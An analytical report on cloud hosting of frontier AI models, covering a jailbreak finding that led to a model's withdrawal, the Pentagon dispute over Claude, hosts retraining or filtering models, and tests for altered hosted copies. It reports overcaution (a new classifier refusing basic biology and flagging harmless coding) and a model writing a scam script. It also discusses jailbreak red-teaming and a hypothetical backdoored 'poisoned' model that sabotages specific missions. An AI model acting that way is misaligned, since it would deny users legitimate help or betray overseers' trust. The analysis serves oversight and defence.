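Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Anthropic had committed to spending $100 billion on AWS infrastructure, according to the Miami Herald, and it trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. Amazon also sold Fable 5 on Bedrock and had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. In June, Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards, reportedly warned the government about them, and then removed the model from Bedrock.

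Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic are the first reason to see Amazon as a responsible check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a government crackdown could have cost Amazon a great deal. Amazon still told Anthropic, and then officials, about a problem in a product that Amazon itself was selling. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the source of the finding a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, without naming it.

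However, Amazon didn't need to be a host to do any of this. Fable 5 was on general sale, and the researchers found the weakness by sending it prompts, so another customer could have done the same. Being a large cloud provider mattered more afterwards, because it put Jassy in regular contact with senior officials. An independent researcher with the same report would probably have struggled to reach the Treasury Secretary in an afternoon.

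Amazon also doesn't appear to have used the power it had as a host. It knew about the weakness by 11 June, but there is no public evidence that it restricted Fable 5 on Bedrock before the removal on the evening of 12 June, which AWS attributed to Anthropic's request. It may have had no contractual right to restrict the model, or seen little point in removing it from one cloud while people could still buy it elsewhere. It may also have thought the weakness was worth reporting but not serious enough to stop sales.

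The timing is also open to criticism. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they tell others about it, and Anthropic had at most two days between the release and Jassy's call. If the government had asked for Amazon's opinion, though, Amazon would have had trouble defending a decision to stay silent.

No evidence supports the explanation that Amazon wanted to harm Anthropic, and the size of Amazon's investment in the company counts against it. Amazon had a possible motive because it trains its own models, which compete with Claude.

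### Whether the response was out of proportion

Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, attackers could still get almost all the same help from other products after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

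Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, because the model had given the kind of help defenders need. Moussouris is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. Anthropic also ran the tests on other models itself.

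The government based its case on Anthropic's conduct as much as on the finding. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the weakness. Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

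Anthropic hasn't denied that it resisted the informal request. It objects that the government gave it only verbal evidence of the weakness, and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Comparing this one finding with what other models can do doesn't fully settle the matter. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos with extra safeguards, and an administration official told Axios that the government was worried about Mythos because its abilities exceeded those of other models on the market. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore matter more than the same gap in a weaker product, if it showed that attackers might reach the rest of the model's abilities. Anthropic says that this gap led to nothing specific to Mythos and that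 no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. The government has published no evidence that contradicts this.

Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the weakness. That would strengthen the government's position if true, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion. Nolan notes that Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations.

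On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate to the finding. The informal request is easier to defend, since a short pause while Anthropic and the government examined the report would have been much less disruptive than the suspension that followed.

### What Anthropic changed before the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first talks ended two days later without agreement. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

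By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, their view seems at odds with the same department's decision to take the model offline.

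The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reported that days after the return some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. The extra flags affected customers on every cloud, including those who had never bought anything from Amazon.

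Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new safeguards as part of an agreement with the government. Anthropic doesn't call its other promises conditions of the return, and says some reflect work it was already doing.

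Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In the current proposal, Anthropic would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale might have prevented the argument in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. It would also give the three largest hosts a say in when a lab has to act.

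### When each cloud got the model back

Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and on the three clouds "as quickly as possible", but the model may have returned to Bedrock first. A tester at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, got an answer from Fable 5 on Bedrock at 2:50am Eastern Time on 1 July. In an update marked 3:30pm that day, 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable* reported that Anthropic's own services had the model back. Anthropic may have restored it there well before the update, but the delay on Bedrock was clearly short.

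The model was back on Bedrock at that hour, but some routes to it still failed. AWS now listed it in five Regions, including Tokyo and Ireland, up from two at launch.

| Service | Who had to switch the model off | Sign of withdrawal | Sign of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own services | Anthropic | Notice at 8:50pm, 12 June | 1 July |
| Bedrock | AWS | Notice at 9:26pm, 12 June | Working by 2:50am, 1 July |
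| Google's Agent Platform, Google managed | Google | No dated notice | Soon after 1 July; exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Press report only | Soon after 1 July; exact date unclear |
| GitHub Copilot | Probably Anthropic | Notice on 12 June | 1 July |

GitHub announced on 1 July that Copilot customers could use Fable 5 again. When announcing Claude Sonnet 5, which joined its platform on 30 June, Google Cloud had promised on Google's developer forum that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have published the date Fable 5 came back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that customers of all three clouds regained access soon after 1 July.

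Microsoft kept selling Anthropic's other models. It made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

Anthropic grouped Foundry with the clouds where Fable 5 would return later, which is odd because Anthropic runs the model there on its own infrastructure. However, Microsoft handles sign-in, billing and the catalogue listing, and one of these may have needed Microsoft's help. A lab that operates its own service on a cloud provider's platform could therefore withdraw a model on its own but still need the provider to resume sales.

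## Claude in classified government clouds

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it switched off its own servers and asked the commercial hosts to do the same. Anthropic says it can't shut down the copies of Claude on the US military's classified networks, which outsiders can't reach over the internet. This became important in court after the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, claimed that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation.

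### The dispute behind the court record

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

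Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

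### What Anthropic can do after installation

Once Anthropic has given Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the installed copy, or see the Pentagon's prompts, according to a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. He also said the model doesn't change on its own. Judge Rita Lin summarised his evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

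Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Unlike the safeguards on commercial Claude, the tool can't block a request or affect the model's behaviour.

The two bans were therefore only promises in a contract. If an analyst had used Claude to search Americans' phone records in bulk, Anthropic would have received no alert and would have had to learn of it from the Pentagon, a contractor or the press. It could then have complained, gone to court or refused to supply another model. Claude's training might have led it to refuse at the time, but only if the prompts revealed what the analyst was doing.

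| | Before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anthropic decides | Nobody at Anthropic can change them in the installed copy |
| Usage limits | Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiate | Anthropic can enforce them only through the contract |
| Monitoring | Not applicable | The tool records scores that Anthropic can't see |
| Updates | Anthropic trains a new model | The Pentagon decides whether to install it |
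| Shutdown | Anthropic can decline to supply the model | Anthropic can't do it |

An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. This suggests one way a lab in this position might raise a concern. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic, later cited the executive's comment as a reason for distrust. But he didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it.

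Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Even if his account is right, Anthropic had no technical way to make the Pentagon wait for an answer.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, and independent researchers can't inspect a classified network to check his account. But the government, which could have contradicted him and had a strong reason to, offered no evidence that Anthropic had a way into the network and didn't claim that its own audit of the company's technology had found tampering. This makes his account more credible than an ordinary company statement.

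### Who approves a new version

To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, because it can't patch Claude like ordinary software. According to Ramasamy, outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before anyone can use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and the Pentagon controls when a new model goes into use.

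Cloud providers therefore help check the lab's work as well as supplying the computers, but it isn't clear how much power this gives them. In her account of the testing, Lin doesn't name Amazon Web Services (AWS) or any other provider, or describe a case in which a provider rejected a model. Her ruling is evidence that hosts test Claude for the Pentagon, but not that AWS could block an update the Pentagon wanted.

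The arrangement also limits what Anthropic can fix. If it found a dangerous flaw in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but the flawed model would keep running until someone with access removed it.

### How the government's claim changed

In a 2 March 2026 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March, he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the model before or during an operation.

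At a hearing that month, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not change Claude once it was on government systems. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer, Hamilton, did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might manipulate future updates. Courthouse News quotes him asking, "What happens if Anthropic installs a kill switch". Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" model.

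This second claim is harder to dismiss because Anthropic does control the training. A lab could in principle train a model to behave normally in most situations but give bad advice when it recognised a particular kind of mission. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, so the model might pass if none of them involved that kind of mission.

But the same is true of any lab's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" AI. It also gave no evidence that existing tests would miss such tampering. The government argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

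The Pentagon's conduct casts doubt on how much it feared sabotage, since it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to supply a model or to keep negotiating for one. Three days before the designation was announced, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

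### Why two courts reached different results

In August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That law refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

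The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". He said the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company might manipulate the model's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised.

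The appeals court could accept that Anthropic has no remote access and still rule against it, because Katsas was concerned with what the company does before delivery. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the second law doesn't require a bad motive.

The ruling could make trained refusals a liability for any lab that sells to the Pentagon. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in the law to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every lab arranges how its model behaves. Anthropic argues that this reading turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor.

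The majority may not have meant to go that far, because it also relied on the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

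### Whether commercial hosts had to stop selling Claude

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal designation. He wrote that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell to the military, so his order, taken literally, would have made each choose between its military contracts and Claude. Amazon and Google might also have had to stop renting Anthropic the computers it uses to train and run its models.

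Anthropic told customers that the designation was much narrower. Its chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The Justice Department later took a similar position in court. It gave an assurance that defence contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

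Amazon, Microsoft and Google evidently accepted the narrower reading, because they kept selling Claude to other customers. All three offered Fable 5 in June, while the second designation was in force. The appeals court had refused to suspend it in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

These sales don't show that the hosts would have defied Hegseth's broader order. Lin had blocked it on 26 March, and the government eventually conceded that the order had no basis in statute. The hosts also had commercial reasons to keep Claude.

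Some other companies were more cautious. Many defence contractors looked for ways to stop relying on Claude before Lin's March ruling. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it.

A government could therefore affect a lab's commercial sales without giving the lab an order. If the three large hosts had followed Hegseth's wording, a bank with no military work could have lost Claude on Bedrock or Google's managed service, and Anthropic itself could not have kept either service running.

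Government customers can also cut off a model quickly. Within hours of Trump's announcement, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the agency that runs USAi, a shared AI service for the government, suspended Anthropic's models there. In both cases the customer made the decision and carried it out, though these were not classified military systems.

### What OpenAI says it kept

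OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI says it kept control of its safety systems and how it deploys its models. If that is accurate, it has some of the control after delivery that Anthropic lacks. For example, if OpenAI runs a classifier between soldiers and the model, it could tighten the classifier after noticing a new kind of misuse, without training another model. The change might take effect during an operation.

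That is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic, so it is odd that the Pentagon would accept it from OpenAI. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI to use the power sparingly, or OpenAI's control may be more limited than it sounds, perhaps because the Pentagon has to approve any change. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo that The Information published, calling OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just made a deal with the customer Anthropic had lost, so his opinion is weak evidence of how the system works.

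The oversight section of the released contract is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff see prompts or alerts from classified systems, or who can override a block. They also can't tell whether OpenAI could stop a use that the Pentagon considered lawful but OpenAI believed broke their agreement.

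## When the hosted copy behaves differently from the lab's own

A model bought through a cloud provider may behave differently from the copy the lab runs, either because the host changed something on purpose or because someone made a mistake in the software that runs the model. In 2025, Microsoft deliberately changed two models on Azure, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek's R1. In the summer of that year, errors made Claude and OpenAI's gpt-oss perform differently depending on which service customers used.

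These differences can affect safety because a lab tests its own copy before release, and the results may not apply to the copy the host's customers use.

### Microsoft's restrictions on Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops Grok and offers it as a chatbot on the social network X. It had not published the weights of Grok 3, so Microsoft needed an agreement with xAI to host the model. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal came days after xAI had to stop the chatbot from repeatedly bringing up South Africa. Microsoft runs Grok on its own infrastructure and bills customers itself, according to Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval*.

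When Grok 3 arrived on Azure in May 2025, TechCrunch described it as "decidedly more locked down" than Grok on X, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *xAI's Grok 3 Comes To Microsoft Azure*. The restrictions probably came from software around the model. Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) describes an optional filter for Grok's answers that customers can make stricter or looser, and doesn't mention any retraining. Microsoft may not have caused all of the difference, because xAI writes the chatbot's standing instructions on X, while Azure customers write their own.

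Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relays a report from The Verge that Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had produced "ugly" safety findings. Microsoft therefore gave only selected customers access at first. It later opened the model to everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*.

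Microsoft turned its filter on by default for Grok 4. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says the company worked with xAI for a month to "enhance responsible design", but doesn't specify whether xAI changed the model's weights then.

*Grok 4* (2025), Microsoft's information page for customers, says the company found the model "less aligned" in tests than the other models it sells directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft told customers to add their own safety instructions and use the filter, but warned that the filter might not cover every kind of harm the model could produce.

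Microsoft was stricter in hosting Grok than xAI was. It delayed general access and added a filter that xAI's own customers didn't have to use, but it left the model's training to xAI.

### How Microsoft retrained DeepSeek R1

Microsoft went further with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, by changing the weights. DeepSeek had published them under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute them, so Microsoft didn't need the lab's permission. Microsoft released its version, MAI-DS-R1, on Azure and as a free download. GitHub (2025) added the model to its catalogue on 17 April.

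Microsoft wanted the new model to answer questions that R1 avoided and to refuse harmful requests more often. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* describes the first aim as reducing restrictions "aligned" with the Chinese Communist Party.

To make the training data for the first aim, Microsoft's staff collected keywords on topics that R1 blocked, according to Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model for the company. The staff turned each keyword into several questions and translated the questions into other languages. They then used R1 and Microsoft's internal models to write answers, along with the reasoning that led to them, which produced about 350,000 examples. For the second aim, they added 110,000 examples on safety and on requests a model should decline, taken from Tulu 3, a public data set.

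To test the first aim, Microsoft gave three models 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of them. R1-1776, a version of R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained for a similar purpose, answered 99.1%. Microsoft says its model answered 2.2 times as many as the original R1, which implies that R1 answered about 45%. This is odd, because Microsoft describes the prompts as ones R1 had blocked. R1 may block a topic in some languages or on some attempts but not on others.

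Microsoft also had an internal AI model rate how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 4. MAI-DS-R1's ratings were 2.1 times as high as R1's and 1.3 times as high as R1-1776's. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1-1776 scored lower because it tended to follow a template.

To test the second aim, Microsoft gave the models 320 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. It used a publicly available classifier to check both the answers and the written reasoning. MAI-DS-R1 produced harmful content less than half as often as either of the other two models. When asked to write a script for a romance scam, for example, R1 wrote one and labelled it educational, while MAI-DS-R1 refused. According to Microsoft, MAI-DS-R1 did as well as R1 on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding.

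The harm results are more convincing than the ratings, because outsiders can repeat the HarmBench test but can't use Microsoft's internal judge. Microsoft doesn't report how often the new model wrongly refuses harmless requests. A bank training its staff to recognise romance scams might prefer R1's answer.

Microsoft sold its retrained version of DeepSeek's model under a new name, so customers could tell it wasn't the original. Retraining is harder to notice if a host keeps the original name. There is no public evidence that a large cloud provider has done this to a closed model, whose weights the lab keeps private.

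### When a modifier becomes the legal provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of the new version if its additional training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For most models, the company's duties then cover only the modification.

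If a modifier does not know how much computing power the original took, the guidelines use a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

Microsoft was almost certainly far below this limit with R1. If each of its 460,000 examples contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and Microsoft trained on all of them three times, it would have used about 2.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion to train the model on which it built R1. Each token takes roughly the same computation in both cases, so Microsoft's training would have used about one five-thousandth of the original amount. Generating the answers took more computing power, but almost certainly not enough to come near a third.

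Microsoft therefore probably isn't the legal provider of MAI-DS-R1 under this test, although Microsoft (2025) names itself as the model's developer in a summary of the training data. Microsoft also states there that text was "not part of the training data", which seems to be a mistake, since it retrained the model on text. Adding a filter to Grok doesn't train the model, so xAI remains Grok's provider under the same rule. Microsoft may still have duties under other parts of the Act.

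The Commission's threshold measures computing power, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Microsoft more than doubled the share of sensitive questions that R1 answered and more than halved its harmful answers, using a tiny fraction of the computing power that would have made Microsoft the provider.

### The faults that affected Claude in August 2025

Hosted copies can also differ because of errors. In early August 2025, users started complaining that Claude's answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults and says that the company never lowers quality to cope with demand.

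The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle very long conversations, and from 5 August about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to them by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and the problem grew. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so a user whose message was misrouted could get a long run of bad answers.

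The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens seem likely, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer.

The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude gives each possible token a probability and picks at random from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find those tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips, sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results. A workaround Anthropic wrote in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding this bug. In late August, Anthropic removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause.

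| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Bedrock | Google's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Unlikely tokens in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine | None | None |
| Wrong choice of likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None | None |

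The first fault affected up to 160,000 of every million Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 1,800 on Bedrock and fewer than four on Google's platform. Customers who used Claude through a cloud provider were therefore much less affected by it than those who bought it from the lab.

The hosts may not deserve credit for this. Anthropic made the configuration error on its own servers and doesn't say that Amazon or Google caught any of the faults. The hosts' customers may simply have benefited from using separate machines that Anthropic's changes hadn't reached.

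The repair took longer to reach the hosts' customers than the lab's first announcement might suggest. Anthropic started correcting the first fault on 4 September and finished by 16 September on its own service and Google's platform, and by 18 September on Bedrock. Anthropic doesn't explain the two extra days, but AWS runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic may have had to wait for AWS to install the new software.

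Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when its engineers could read users' conversations, which made examples of the problem hard to find. The engineers couldn't have read any conversations on Bedrock. A fault that appeared only there might have taken longer to diagnose, because Anthropic would have had to rely on AWS and customer complaints.

Anthropic says it holds every platform to "strict equivalence standards", but its tests missed these faults for weeks. It has since promised to test its live systems continuously.

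### How gpt-oss scored on different hosts

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, so many companies could host the same model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested it on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It ran the exam 32 times on each host, requesting the "high" reasoning setting. Willison (2025) recorded the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, both when they first came out and on 20 August, after some hosts had made fixes.

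| Host | First median score | Score on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Six hosts, including Fireworks and Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google | Not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

The exam has 30 questions, so a typical run got 28 right on the best hosts and 24 right on Azure.

Microsoft traced Azure's low score to an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. That version ignored the customer's choice of reasoning setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score rose to match the leaders'.

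CompactifAI's score has a different explanation. The company deliberately changed the model by compressing it to make it cheaper to run, although it advertises that its models keep their original accuracy.

Nobody seems to have explained Amazon's result publicly. The hosted model was also weak outside mathematics. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock trailed the best hosts by 6.3 percentage points on a test of graduate-level science and by 4.9 on a test of following instructions. He adds that its scores later improved.

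OpenAI couldn't correct these copies itself because it had given up control of them when it published the weights. Durner quotes Romain Huet, who runs OpenAI's work with developers, warning that results could vary because hosts had implemented the model differently. OpenAI worked with the hosts and published a compatibility test so that they could check their versions.

The August scores cover mathematics, science and following instructions, so they don't show whether a badly configured host also makes a model easier to misuse. It might, because a model that reasons for less time may be worse at recognising a disguised harmful request. Someone would have to compare refusals across hosts to find out.

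### A statistical test for altered models

Exam scores are a crude way to detect a changed model. Two copies can get the same number of answers right and still differ in what they write, and many tasks have no right answer to check. A year before the gpt-oss comparison, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a more general method. It needs only a set of outputs from a trusted reference copy and another from the host, and it tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

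A single pair of answers can't settle this, because the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore has four steps:

1. Choose some prompts and send each one to both copies about ten times.
2. Compare the answers to the same prompt in pairs and give each pair a similarity score. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token.
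3. Combine the scores into one number: average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.
4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the number again. Repeat this many times. If the original number is larger than nearly all the random ones, the two copies probably differ.

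The number in the third step is an estimate of the "maximum mean discrepancy". As a simplified example, suppose each answer to the prompt is a colour, and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference copy outputs "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.5. If the host's copy always outputs "red", its own answers match with probability 1, and they match the reference copy's with probability 0.5. The result is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the host's copy behaved exactly like the reference, the result would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

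Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with less numerical precision to save money. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected these changes in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in precision from 32 bits to 16.

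The test could also detect retraining. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of code for only 42 steps, and the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles. Anyone who has the original weights should therefore be able to easily detect a change as large as Microsoft's to R1.

In summer 2024, researchers tested four of Meta's Llama models on nine commercial hosts. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one model on one host. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run reference copies themselves. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference copy. Eleven endpoints did, including three of Amazon's four. All four of Azure's passed. The researchers did not test Google. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

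Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as a completely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference or show that the host's copy is worse. Amazon might have quantised its Llama models, set them up incorrectly or made some harmless change. Passing also doesn't prove that two copies are identical, since ten answers to each of 25 prompts can miss a change that appears only on other subjects. For example, a host that had made a model less likely to refuse questions about explosives might still pass a test based on Wikipedia articles.

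### Whether anyone has tested closed models on the large clouds

The same method could work for a closed model. A customer can't run a reference copy of Claude, but can collect answers from Anthropic's own service and compare them with answers from Bedrock. No published study appears to have made this comparison in a controlled way for a closed model on Azure, Bedrock or Google's platform.

Recent research has mostly looked at resellers, which pass customers' requests on to models that other companies run:

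| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | Three unofficial resellers with official services | One reseller's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed on two tests |
| *KBF* | 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms with reference copies | 12 differed |
| *Ventor-QTest* | Six outside hosts with a model's official service | All six differed |
| *AgentProv* | Nine closed OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's API | None differed |

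*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test and another method of identifying models. *KBF* (2026) relied on patterns of gaps in a model's knowledge. Ten of its 12 mismatches involved Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash matched everywhere. Resellers have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model for an expensive one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have much more to lose from doing so, and they have contracts with the labs, so these results are weak evidence about them.

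*Ventor-QTest* (2026) is closer to cloud hosting, because its six outside hosts include the cloud services of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu. It used only 12 test contexts and one configuration, so it doesn't establish how the hosts differ in ordinary use.

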